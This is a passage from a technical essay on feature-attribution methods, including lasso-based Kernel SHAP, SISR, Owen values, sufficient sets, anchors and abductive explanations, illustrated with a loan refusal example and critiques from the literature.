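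The lasso doesn't always find the best set. If we apply it to the loan regression and replace the full coalition's infinite weight with a large finite one, it selects features in this order: missed payments, card balance, credit history, recent applications, loan amount, few accounts, change of address and, finally, long employment. The penalty keeps the fitted total below 0.42 for most of this process, and a negative coefficient would lower it further.

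With a limit of three features, the lasso therefore selects the best set. With a limit of five, it selects the five largest positive values, and the refit has a squared distance of 0.0174. Replacing the loan amount with long employment would reduce this distance to 0.0095. With a limit of seven, the lasso omits long employment (−0.12) and keeps the change of address (+0.03).

LIME's lasso selected long employment second from the same eight effects. Its free intercept can absorb the missing total, so a negative coefficient brings no extra penalty. Two methods that select features with the lasso can therefore treat one of the most important features differently, even in an additive model with no sampling error.

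### Choosing features for a whole model

Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes replacing the lasso with a direct limit on the number of non-zero values. The value function in this method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR), measures how well a model performs across a whole dataset with each subset of features. The lender could therefore use SISR to learn which features its model relies on in general, but not why one applicant was refused.

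SISR also changes the scale on which contributions add up. Suppose one feature is worth 3, another is worth 4 and the two together are worth 5. The values don't add up, but their squares do, since 9 + 16 = 25. SISR looks for an increasing function $T$ that makes the transformed coalition values as additive as possible:

$$\min_{\gamma,\,T}\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(T(v(S))-\sum_{i\in S}\gamma_i\Bigr)^2$$

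Here $v(\varnothing)$ is set to zero, $\gamma_i$ is feature $i$'s contribution on the new scale, and at most $s$ of the contributions can be nonzero. Their squares must sum to 1, because otherwise the method could fit perfectly by setting everything to zero. The algorithm alternates between finding the best increasing function for the current contributions and updating the contributions. In each update, it adjusts them, keeps the $s$ largest in absolute size and rescales those. The paper claims "global convergence guarantees", but its theorem shows only that the error never rises while the algorithm adjusts the contributions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best set of features.

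In simulations with 3 relevant features out of 10 to 25, SISR found all three in every run when the noise was low. At the highest noise level, it found 81% of them on average with 10 features and 62% with 25. These figures somewhat overstate how well SISR selects features, because it could keep up to one and a half times as many features as were relevant, and the score didn't penalize it for keeping irrelevant ones.

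The paper's credit example used 1,000 German loan records with 20 features and a sample of 1,000 coalitions. Length of residence had a negative ordinary Shapley value, which nearly quadrupled in size on a performance scale that penalises risk more heavily. SISR gave this feature a value close to zero on both scales. With a limit of four features, chosen by a statistical criterion, the main results were similar on both scales.

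On prostate cancer data, ordinary Shapley values gave one clinical sign, seminal vesicle invasion, more than 10% of the total importance, while SISR gave it almost none. The paper treats this as a correction, partly because the sign adds little to a regression that already contains the other measurements. I don't think this shows the Shapley value is wrong. It credits a feature for information that other features also carry, as it did with the copied features. Whether that is an error depends on the question being asked.

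The criticisms She makes of the lasso also apply only partly to KernelExplainer. One is that the penalty shrinks the values, but the refit removes the shrinkage. Another is that users can't tell in advance how many features a given penalty will leave, but `num_features` sets the number directly. A third is that the lasso often selects the wrong variables when they are correlated. In Kernel SHAP, the regression's variables record whether each feature is present in a coalition, so their correlations come from how the coalitions are chosen and weighted, not from the applicants' data. The selection can still go wrong, as the loan example shows.

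Unlike Kernel SHAP with a limit on the number of features, SISR gives contributions that add up only after the transformation, and then only approximately. A reader therefore can't add the reported numbers to recover the model's performance. There would be no reason to accept this drawback for the refused applicant's model, which is already additive on the original scale.

### Long inputs to language models

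Sparse regression is especially useful when a language model answers a question from a long document. The document may contain hundreds of sentences, each test of a deletion requires another run of the model, and the answer often depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced ContextCite for this task in 2024. It deletes random selections of sentences, measures how likely the model is to give the same answer without them, and fits a lasso to the log odds of that answer. In their experiments, 32 runs were generally enough to identify influential sentences better than the model's attention weights or gradients did. Deleting one sentence at a time would take one run per sentence. Like LIME, ContextCite doesn't require its coefficients to sum to the prediction gap.

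A weighted sum of single sentences can fail to explain an answer that depends on combining two facts from different places. SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues published in 2025, searches for such interactions between inputs. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of finding interactions. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and chooses which inputs to delete so that it can recover those interactions with techniques from signal processing and error-correcting codes. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

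SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs for one explanation. ProxySPEX, a successor from the same research group, needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the fact that when a large group of inputs interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the language model's output on the altered inputs, then extracts the important interactions from the trees.

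A few interactions can involve many features. If an answer depends on five separate groups of ten words, a reader still has fifty words to look at.

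## Grouping features or simplifying the model

Limiting a regression to a few features shortens a Shapley explanation, but it credits those features with the effects of others. A Shapley explanation can also be short without breaking any axiom if the game has few players or most of them are null. Grouping features reduces the number of players, and training a model that uses few features makes the other features null.

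### Groups as players

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, sort the features into groups and let each group join or leave as a whole. They then apply the ordinary Shapley formula to the groups. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of all $G$ groups, the value of group $A$ is

$$\phi_A=\sum_{\mathcal{T}\subseteq\mathcal{G}\setminus\{A\}}\frac{|\mathcal{T}|!\,(G-|\mathcal{T}|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(\mathcal{T}\cup A)-v(\mathcal{T})\bigr]$$

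Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of groups, $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of groups in it, and $v(\mathcal{T})$ is the value when every feature in those groups is present. All four axioms hold for the groups, so their Shapley values still sum to the prediction gap.

Grouping also saves computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of coalitions falls by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

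Jullum and colleagues used a random forest to predict which car insurance customers would make a claim, and grouped its 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. For a man with ten points on his driving record and a recently revoked licence, the track record considerably raised the predicted probability of a claim. But a single value for the track record doesn't show whether the points or the revocation mattered more. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that groups can hide the contributions of single features, but they think the benefits far outweigh this risk when there are many features.

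### When a group's value differs from the sum

In the additive loan model, a group's value is the sum of its members' Shapley values, but this isn't true in general. In the earlier model that multiplies three inputs, with reference values of 0, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so features 1 and 2 have 2/3 between them. If they form a group, the game has two players, the group and feature 3. The prediction is 0 unless both are present, so each gets 1/2.

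The model and the case are the same, but feature 3's value rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because two players now share the joint effect instead of three. The two calculations agree if every joint effect either stays within one group or involves only two features, because two features from different groups each get half of their joint effect with or without grouping.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the calculations also agree if the model is a sum of functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They broke these conditions in simulations with ten features. In linear models, the difference between the calculations grew with the correlation between groups, but adding products of two features from different groups had no effect, as expected from the half-and-half split. They also report large differences for a non-linear model with independent features. Its interactions involve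 only pairs of features, so the exact values should agree, and the differences may come from the random samples used to estimate them.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing the Shapley values of a group's features, because the sum isn't the Shapley value of the group and it requires computing every feature's value first. The sum does let a reader check the short list of groups against the full list of features. Owen values allow the same check, and within each group they add up to the group's own Shapley value.

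### Owen values

The Owen value divides the gap among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. It is an average over orders of arrival, like the Shapley value, but it uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. For feature $i$ in group $A$, it is

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{\mathcal{T}\subseteq\mathcal{G}\setminus\{A\}}\ \sum_{S\subseteq A\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|\mathcal{T}|!\,(G-|\mathcal{T}|-1)!}{G!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|A|-|S|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl[v(\mathcal{T}\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(\mathcal{T}\cup S)\bigr]$$

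If features 1 and 2 form a group, they must be next to each other in the order, which leaves four of the six orders: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. The last feature added completes the set and gets the credit. Feature 3 is last in two of the four orders and features 1 and 2 in one each, so feature 3 gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

The members' Owen values sum to the group's value, and the values of all the features sum to the prediction gap. According to *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021), the Owen value reduces to the Shapley value when every group has one member. Symmetry holds only between groups and between members of the same group, which is why features 1 and 3 do the same thing in the model but one receives half as much as the other. Whoever chooses the groups therefore needs a reason for them.

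Owen values let the lender show a few groups first and break one down if the applicant asks, though eight features still have eight values. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values when several signals, such as signs of fraud, come from the same channel of evidence. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) applied them to a credit model with several features about past-due payments. The Owen values attributed much more to one group than two methods that ignore groups did.

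A group can also contain smaller groups. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses Owen values for such hierarchies to explain images. The SHAP software can build a hierarchy from the correlations between features, and according to its documentation, the results are then Owen values. If the hierarchy splits eight features in two at every step, only 128 of their 40,320 possible orders remain.

### Columns that encode one feature

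Most models can't take a category such as "self-employed" as input, so software turns the feature into columns of zeros and ones, one for each category (one-hot encoding). People often add up the columns' Shapley values to get a value for the original feature. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) shows that this sum is generally wrong, and that splitting a feature into columns can also change the values of the other features.

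Take a model that returns 1 for self-employed applicants with unpaid debts and 0 for everyone else. The self-employed, employees and retired people each make up a third of applicants, and half of each group have unpaid debts. The average output is 1/6, so the gap for a self-employed applicant with unpaid debts is 5/6. Conditional removal gives these values:

| How the model encodes employment | Employment | Unpaid debts |
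|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Three columns, added up | 0.458 | 0.375 |
| Two columns, added up | 0.528 | 0.306 |

The last row has no column for the self-employed, because zeros in the other two columns identify them. The model makes the same predictions in every row, but the values differ because a single column may reveal only part of the feature, such as that the applicant isn't retired. If the columns form one group, they reveal the whole feature together, so the values match the first row.

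In a simulated example, Amoukou and colleagues found that adding up the columns' Shapley values could even reverse the sign of a feature's value. In a random forest that used four categorical features from census data, it changed the ranking of the features in 10% of 5,000 cases. They studied only conditional removal, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that Owen values can recover the original feature's value under interventional removal.

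### Active and null coalitions

*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaun, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, uses groups to shorten the list even more. It looks for the smallest set of features that keeps the model's decision the same with high probability, such as 90%, when the others are unknown. This set is the active coalition and the other features are the null coalition, though they needn't be null in the sense of the axiom.

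The method then defines a new game with only the active features as players. The whole null coalition joins as soon as the first active feature does. The active features' values still sum to the original gap, but they now include the null coalition's effect.

For the refused applicant, missed payments and the card balance can form the active coalition, because they bring the score to 0.56 when the other six features are at their reference values. Those six have a combined effect of +0.16. Each active feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an extra 0.08, for a total of 0.24 for missed payments and 0.18 for the card balance. Kernel SHAP would return the same two values if it kept only these features.

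In a simulated case, the active values ranked the relevant features correctly, while the ordinary Shapley values ranked an irrelevant one first. The method therefore seems better for choosing features than for measuring their effects. The published version of the paper leaves the method out.

### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence. Grouping by dependence is useful under conditional removal, which spreads credit over correlated features. Hierarchical clustering can find these groups. It starts with single features and repeatedly merges the most strongly correlated ones until the user decides to stop.

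Suppose the lender tries both approaches for the refused applicant, and the clustering puts together four features that tend to vary with age.

| Grouping | Features in the group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| By meaning | Missed payments, card balance, recent applications, loan amount | +0.39 |
| By meaning | Credit history, few accounts | +0.12 |
| By meaning | Employment, change of address | −0.09 |
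| By correlation | Missed payments, card balance | +0.26 |
| By correlation | Recent applications, loan amount | +0.13 |
| By correlation | Employment, credit history, few accounts, change of address | +0.03 |

Both lists sum to 0.42, but they give the applicant different impressions. In the second, the group of four seems almost irrelevant because the −0.12 for employment nearly cancels the +0.15 for the other three features. A lender that wanted to play down the short credit history could choose this grouping. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help.

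The groups also need names. A label such as "stability" is probably too vague for a refusal letter, because the CFPB objects to overly general reasons.

### Why scores for single features can fail

*Sum-of-Parts* makes a stronger case for groups by showing a limit on how accurately any list of feature scores can predict the effect of adding features to an empty input. Its test function takes $d$ features, each 0 or 1, in three equal blocks. It adds the product of all the features in blocks 1 and 2 to the product of all those in blocks 2 and 3. For each subset of features, the error is the difference between the actual change in output and the sum of the subset's scores. The paper proves a lower bound on the total error over all subsets, and in its calculations this bound grows exponentially with $d$.

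If every score is zero, the total error for $d$ features is $2^{d/3+1}$. This grows more slowly than the number of subsets, which doubles with each new feature, so the average error per subset falls. With 12 features, the total error is 32 across 4,096 subsets, an average of less than 0.01.

Scores of zero don't add up to the prediction, and the problem is more serious when scores must do so. In a product of $d$ inputs instead of three, each input has a Shapley value of $1/d$. The scores of any half of the features sum to 1/2, but the model returns 0 unless it has all $d$ features. The average error over all subsets approaches 1/2 as $d$ grows.

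Grouping features removes the error if each product has its own group. These groups can overlap, as the two products in block 2 do, whereas group Shapley values and Owen values put each feature in only one group. An explanation with one group per product in effect lists the interaction terms from Shapley's proof without splitting them among the features.

The method in *Sum-of-Parts* learns which groups of features to use. One trained component selects up to 20 groups for each input, each containing the fifth of the features that it scores highest. The original model makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second component weights these predictions, giving many of them a weight of zero. The final prediction is their weighted sum, so the explanation is exact for this new combined model. The paper reports better performance than earlier networks with similar built-in explanations. But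 a fifth of an image is still a lot to look at, and a group's weight doesn't show how the model used the features inside it.

### Models that use few features

A feature that the model never uses has a Shapley value of zero under interventional removal, but not always under conditional removal. Under interventional removal, a model that uses only four features therefore has at most four non-zero Shapley values for any applicant. The lender could get such a model by training a linear model with a lasso penalty. Unlike the lasso in KernelExplainer, this one changes the model itself, so the short list omits no feature with a non-zero value.

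The whole model has to be sparse for its explanations to be short. In a single decision tree, features that the tree doesn't split on get a value of zero, but a forest's explanation adds up the values from all its trees. Five hundred trees that use three features each can easily use every feature the lender has between them.

Even when a model uses only a few features in each case, the others can have non-zero Shapley values. Amoukou and colleagues describe a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 5 is negative and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. If feature 5 is negative, the model ignores features 3 and 4, but both can still have non-zero Shapley values. This is because the calculation replaces feature 5 with reference values when it is absent, and features 3 and 4 matter when those values are positive. If the features are independent and feature 5 is positive half the time,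 the Shapley values of features 3 and 4 are each a quarter of the effect that feature would have if feature 5 were positive. Using a single reference case with a negative feature 5 would make both values zero.

A sparse model may also be less accurate. If the lender drops features that help predict default, it will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to some who will default. The refused applicant might get a different decision under the new model.

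### Training for concentrated attributions

Neural networks rarely ignore an input completely, but some training methods make a few inputs dominate. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018; published in 2020) studies adversarial training, which is designed to protect models against small, deliberate changes to their inputs. This method replaces each training example with the altered version that the model handles worst, changing no input by more than a limit $\varepsilon$.

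For a one-layer model with weights $w$ and a label $y$ of 1 or −1, this changes the loss from $g(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$ to

$$g\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\bigr),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The lasso uses the same sum as its penalty, though it adds it outside the loss. Under some assumptions, training then tends to push a feature's weight towards zero if its association with the label is weaker than $\varepsilon$.

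Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training to training with a lasso penalty on three image datasets and two tabular ones. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, whose values also sum to the prediction gap. The table gives the average increase in the Gini index and the loss of accuracy, both relative to ordinary training.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, lasso | Accuracy lost |
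|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (tabular) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (tabular) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, gave similar results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Most of the gains are modest, and a higher index doesn't mean any value is exactly zero. Chalasani and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but the 4.7% loss on Fashion-MNIST is large enough to matter. The two tabular datasets, where they trained logistic regressions, are closest to the lender's situation. On these, the lasso did almost as well, and on Spambase it reduced accuracy much less.

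The lasso did little for the deep networks. An input's influence there depends on many layers of weights, so a penalty on the weights may not reduce it. When $\varepsilon$ is small, adversarial training acts on that influence more directly, because the worst alteration raises the loss by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the loss's absolute gradients with respect to the inputs. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) studies saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and likewise attributes their sparsity under adversarial training to a penalty of the lasso's type. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero, the maps approach a sparse map, but ordinary training, where $\varepsilon$ is zero, produces a noisy one.

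Other follow-up work supports the original finding. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), adversarial training produced structured saliency maps, but ordinary training with a penalty did not. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) found that adversarially trained networks tend to need fewer pixels to guarantee a prediction on MNIST. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under input noise, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output.

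## Sets of features that are enough to keep the prediction

The methods so far divide the prediction gap among all the features, a few of them, or groups of them. We can instead look for a small *sufficient set*, which is a set of features whose values are enough to keep the prediction, exactly or with high probability, when the other features change or are unknown. This approach doesn't assign a number to each feature, so it has no numbers that must add up to the gap.

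### Choosing a set instead of dividing a total

Covert and colleagues describe feature selection as a coarse form of attribution, in which each feature is either in or out. Let $u(S)$ measure how well the features in $S$ do on their own, for example how closely they reproduce the full prediction. Most selection methods then solve one of three problems:

$$\max_{|S|=k} u(S),\qquad \max_{S}\ u(S)-\lambda|S|,\qquad \min_{S}\ |S|\ \text{ subject to }\ u(S)\ge t$$

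The first fixes the number of features, the second applies a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature, and the third searches for the smallest set that reaches a threshold $t$.

These methods keep weak versions of two Shapley axioms. If two features add the same amount to every coalition and a best set contains only one of them, swapping in the other gives an equally good set, but the method doesn't have to report both. In the "1 OR 1" example, either input is enough to keep the result at 1, so a method may report only the first. Covert and colleagues warn that selecting one of several correlated features may mislead users.

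The counterpart of the null-feature axiom is that, for any null feature, at least one best set leaves it out. Covert and colleagues say that all the selection methods they review have this property, but it can fail when the size of the set is fixed. Suppose missed payments add 0.16 to a score, two other features add 0.08 and −0.08, and the model ignores a fourth. If the set must contain exactly two features, only missed payments and the ignored feature together reproduce the score.

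Covert and colleagues found no apparent counterpart of efficiency or linearity, and the remaining properties don't single out one method, so the result depends on settings such as $k$ and $\lambda$. A longer list of reasons may even lack one that appeared on a shorter list. This happens when we apply the first problem to the refused applicant, with absent features at their reference values and $u$ as minus the score's distance from 0.72. The best set of three features is missed payments, the card balance and the short credit history, which give a score of 0.64. The best set of four adds recent credit applications and gives 0.71. The best set of five drops the short credit history and adds the loan amount and change of address. It gives exactly 0.72 because the effects of the three omitted features (0.08, 0.04 and −0.12) cancel.

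### Learned selectors

Trying every set quickly becomes impractical, since a hundred features form about 75 million sets of five. L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains a neural network to choose the set instead. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives its objective as

$$\max_{e}\ I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to } S\sim e(X),$$

where $e$ is the selector, which always picks $k$ features, and $Y$ is the output of the model we want to explain. The mutual information $I(X_S;Y)$ measures how much the selected features reduce our uncertainty about that output.

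The mutual information is itself hard to compute, so L2X approximates it with a second network that tries to predict the model's output from the selected features alone. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) writes the quantity that the two networks maximise together as

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y p_m(y\mid X)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid X\cdot Z)\Bigr].$$

Here $p_m$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the second network, and $Z$ is a list of ones and zeros that sets every unselected feature to zero. Selecting a feature is a yes-or-no choice, which has no gradient to train on, so *Learning to Explain* (2018), the paper that introduced L2X, replaces it with a smooth approximation during training. Once trained, the selector explains a new case in one pass, fast enough for real-time use.

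Two later methods, INVASE and REAL-X, use the second problem above, which adds a penalty for each feature, so the number of features can vary from case to case. For the refused applicant, with error measured as before, a penalty of 0.05 per feature gives four features and a penalty of 0.09 gives two. L2X and REAL-X select features that reproduce the model's output, which is what a lender needs when it has to explain its own decision. INVASE instead selects features that predict the true outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults.

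### When the choice of features gives away the answer

The selector receives every feature before it chooses, so its choice can carry information that the chosen features don't contain. Suppose it can pass only one feature of each loan application to the second network. It could learn to pass employment whenever the model refuses the loan and the change of address whenever the model approves it. The second network would then learn that receiving employment means refusal, whatever its value. The two networks would reproduce every decision, but the explanation for every refusal would be "employment", even though employment counted in our applicant's favour.

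Covert and colleagues credit this objection to Jethani and colleagues, who developed REAL-X and raised it against INVASE. L2X has the same weakness, because it also trains its second network on sets that depend on the case. REAL-X trains that network on randomly chosen sets instead. The network then receives employment alone for both refused and approved applicants, so it can learn only how employment relates to the decision.

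One can also test a selector's choice on the original model. With employment at the applicant's value and every other feature at its reference value, the score is 0.18. That would be an approval, so employment alone doesn't explain the refusal.

### Testing a set against other inputs

Sufficient input subsets, a method Carter and colleagues published in 2019, runs such tests as part of its search. It solves the third problem, looking for a small set of features that keeps the model's output above a threshold when a fixed value replaces every other feature. It first removes features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal leaves the output highest. It then starts from an empty input and restores the features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold.

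For the refused applicant, the method removes employment first, because removing it raises the score, and missed payments last. Restoring missed payments brings the score from 0.30 to 0.46, and restoring the card balance as well brings it to 0.56, which is a refusal. These two features form a sufficient set. A decision may have several sufficient sets with no features in common, so the method can then search among the features it hasn't used. Here, the short credit history, recent applications, loan amount and few accounts would together also be enough, with a score of 0.55.

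These sets are short partly because the test is easy to pass. It replaces long employment with the reference value, which raises the score by 0.12. If the test kept long employment too, the score would be only 0.44, the same as for the list of the three largest values, and the lender would approve.

Anchors allow for more than one replacement. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced them in 2018, two years after LIME. An anchor is a rule, such as "missed payments above two and card balance near its limit", that the case satisfies. Among other cases that satisfy it, the model must give the same prediction with at least a chosen probability $\tau$:

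$$P\bigl(f(Z)=f(x)\mid Z\text{ satisfies the rule}\bigr)\ge\tau$$

The search adds conditions one at a time and estimates this probability, the rule's *precision*, by running the model on sampled cases. If several rules are precise enough, it selects the one that applies to the most cases, which is the rule with the greatest *coverage*.

To calculate the precision exactly for the loan, let every feature take either the applicant's value or the reference value, with equal probability.

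| Features the rule fixes | Cases refused | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% |
| Missed payments | 76% | 50% |
| Missed payments, card balance | 91% | 25% |
| Missed payments, card balance, short credit history | 100% | 12.5% |

If the lender accepts a precision of 90%, two features are enough, and this is the only pair that qualifies. The applicant can also see from the rule when it applies, which isn't possible with a list of Shapley values. But the precision depends on which cases we sample. Among applicants with long employment, like ours, the two-feature rule holds in only 81% of cases.

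### Sets that guarantee the prediction

The strictest methods allow no exceptions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use the term *abductive explanation* for a set $\mathcal{X}$ that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. For a case $v$ with prediction $c$, the condition is

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\rightarrow f(x)=c.$$

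The set must also be minimal, so that removing any feature would break the guarantee. A minimal set may not be the smallest, because another minimal set may contain fewer features.

We can find all such sets for the refused applicant if each feature again takes only the applicant's or the reference value. The worst case for the guarantee is the lowest score possible when the features outside the set can vary. With no features fixed, this minimum is 0.18, reached when the applicant keeps the long employment and every other feature takes its reference value. Fixing one of the seven harmful features raises the minimum by that feature's Shapley value. Fixing employment doesn't change the minimum, which already includes employment's −0.12.

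Fixing the harmful features from the largest down therefore raises the minimum past 0.515 with the fewest features. Missed payments raise it to 0.34, the card balance to 0.44 and the short credit history to 0.52. These three guarantee refusal, so the applicant can't get the loan by changing only the other five features. No other set of three is enough. If recent credit applications replace the short credit history, the minimum is 0.51 and the lender might approve.

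There are twelve other minimal sets, nine with four features and three with five. Two of the five-feature sets don't include missed payments, the feature with the largest Shapley value. So a lender that sends the applicant only one minimal set has to choose among thirteen, and some would make poor refusal letters, because leaving out missed payments could mean leaving out a principal reason for the refusal.

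The guarantee also depends on which values we allow. If asking for less than the reference loan amount could lower the score by another 0.03, the minimum for the three features would be 0.49, and they would no longer guarantee refusal. The definition allows every combination of values, even ones that no real applicant has, so a single impossible combination can require adding another feature to the set. Kumar and colleagues objected to interventional removal because it also uses impossible combinations.

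### The cost of a guarantee

In the loan model, checking a guarantee takes one addition per feature. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows when this remains easy for additive models that output a decision, as ours does. If each feature has only a few possible values, finding the smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time, meaning that the time doesn't grow exponentially as features are added. This is also true of continuous features if each term is a smooth curve made of simple polynomials. But if the terms are neural networks or sets of decision trees and the features have wide ranges of values, even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

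A guarantee can be easier to compute than a probability. For the loan, we can check a guarantee by looking only at the worst combination of the other features, but to find an anchor's exact precision we have to count all the combinations that lead to refusal. Bassan and colleagues show that this counting is generally intractable even when each feature has few possible values, although it becomes feasible if the model's weights have limited numerical precision. The anchors method samples combinations instead, so the precision it reports is an estimate.

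For models that aren't additive, people usually settle for a minimal set instead of the smallest. VoTE-XAI, a tool for models made of many decision trees, starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the prediction is no longer guaranteed without it. Each feature needs only one check, but the order affects which set remains. If we release the applicant's features from the bottom of the original table up, we end with the set of three. If we go from the top down, missed payments and employment are released first, and we end with five features, which are the card balance, short credit history, recent applications, loan amount and change of address.

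### Minimal sets and SHAP on network alerts

In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) compared VoTE-XAI with SHAP on alerts about attacks on mobile networks. They trained a model of 100 decision trees on each of three datasets and explained 268 attacks that the models had correctly detected. They counted the features with positive values for SHAP and the features in one minimal set per alert for VoTE-XAI.

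| Dataset | Features in the model | Positive SHAP values | Features in a minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (network traffic) | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA (control signals) | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (session control) | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The minimal sets were clearly smaller, but how much smaller depends on which SHAP values one counts. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani left out negative values because these weigh against raising an alert, and kept every positive one, however small, to avoid an arbitrary threshold. One could also count all the non-zero values, or only those needed to cover 90% of the total.

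By their method, the refused applicant's Shapley explanation has seven features and the smallest sufficient set has three. Those three are the features with the largest positive Shapley values. In an additive model where each feature has two possible values, we can always find the smallest sufficient set by taking the features with positive Shapley values, largest first, until they guarantee the prediction. So part of the difference in the table may arise because the Shapley explanation includes every feature with a positive value, while the sufficient set includes only enough of them to guarantee the prediction.

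Even 27 to 41 features are a lot for an analyst to read. Speed is less of a problem, since finding one minimal set took about 0.002 seconds or less on average, and SHAP took about 0.03 seconds. Finding all the minimal sets took between half a second and nine seconds per alert on the two smaller datasets, where an alert often had hundreds of them. On the dataset with 478 features, it took about 17 hours on average for a single type of attack.

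The two methods also differed on which features matter. The top features by SHAP all appeared in minimal sets, but some features that appeared in more than 80% of the minimal sets had SHAP values near zero. In one kind of port scan, the total number of bytes was in about 92% of the sets and had an average SHAP value of about zero. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani see this as a limitation of SHAP. But frequency in minimal sets is a doubtful measure of importance. In the loan example, recent credit applications are in nine of the thirteen sets and the card balance is in eight, though the card balance has the larger effect on the score in every situation.

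### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more fundamental objection to Shapley values. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction and is never part of a minimal change that would alter it. They argue that an explanation that ranks such a feature above relevant ones misleads people.

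One example from the literature has four features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. In the case to be explained, all four features are 1, so the model returns 0. Keeping features 1, 2 and 3 at 1 guarantees this result whatever the value of feature 4, because none of the three is 0. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so feature 4 is irrelevant.

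For the Shapley values, absent features take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The average output is 3/16, so the gap is −3/16. Whenever feature 4 joins a coalition, it doubles the expected output, because the model can return 1 only if feature 4 is 1. This adds 3/16 if none of the other three features is present, 1/4 if one or two are, and nothing if all three are. Each of these four sizes has the same weight, so feature 4 receives

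$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{16}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}+0\right)=\frac{11}{64}\approx 0.17.$$

The others share the remaining −23/64 equally and receive about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest value in absolute size.

An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found problems of this kind by searching functions with up to four features. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that these problems can occur with any larger number of features. Adding more features like the first three to the example, while keeping the rule that exactly one of them must be 0, increases the imbalance. With ten features, the irrelevant one receives 0.099 and each of the nine relevant ones −0.012.

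The proofs don't show that such models are common. For ten features, the paper's lower bound is that at least $2^{247}-1$ functions rank some irrelevant feature above a relevant one. That is a huge number, but there are $2^{1024}$ functions in total, so the bound is compatible with the problem being extremely rare. (Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds "fairly loose".)

An irrelevant feature can outrank relevant ones even when the function is an ordinary one. Long employment belongs to none of the refused applicant's thirteen minimal sets, so it is irrelevant in this sense, but its Shapley value is the second largest in absolute size, ahead of six relevant features. (These values are for the score, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva explain a 0-or-1 output.) The ranking would mislead an applicant who read it as a list of what the refusal depends on, but the value itself, −0.12, is correct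 for the score. Similarly, feature 4 has a positive value because it makes an output of 1 more likely, even though the actual output is 0.

I therefore think the title *A Refutation of Shapley Values* is too strong. The proofs show that we can't determine from a feature's share of the gap whether the prediction depends on that feature in the logical sense. They would refute Shapley values only if an explanation had to include that information.

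### Changing the value function

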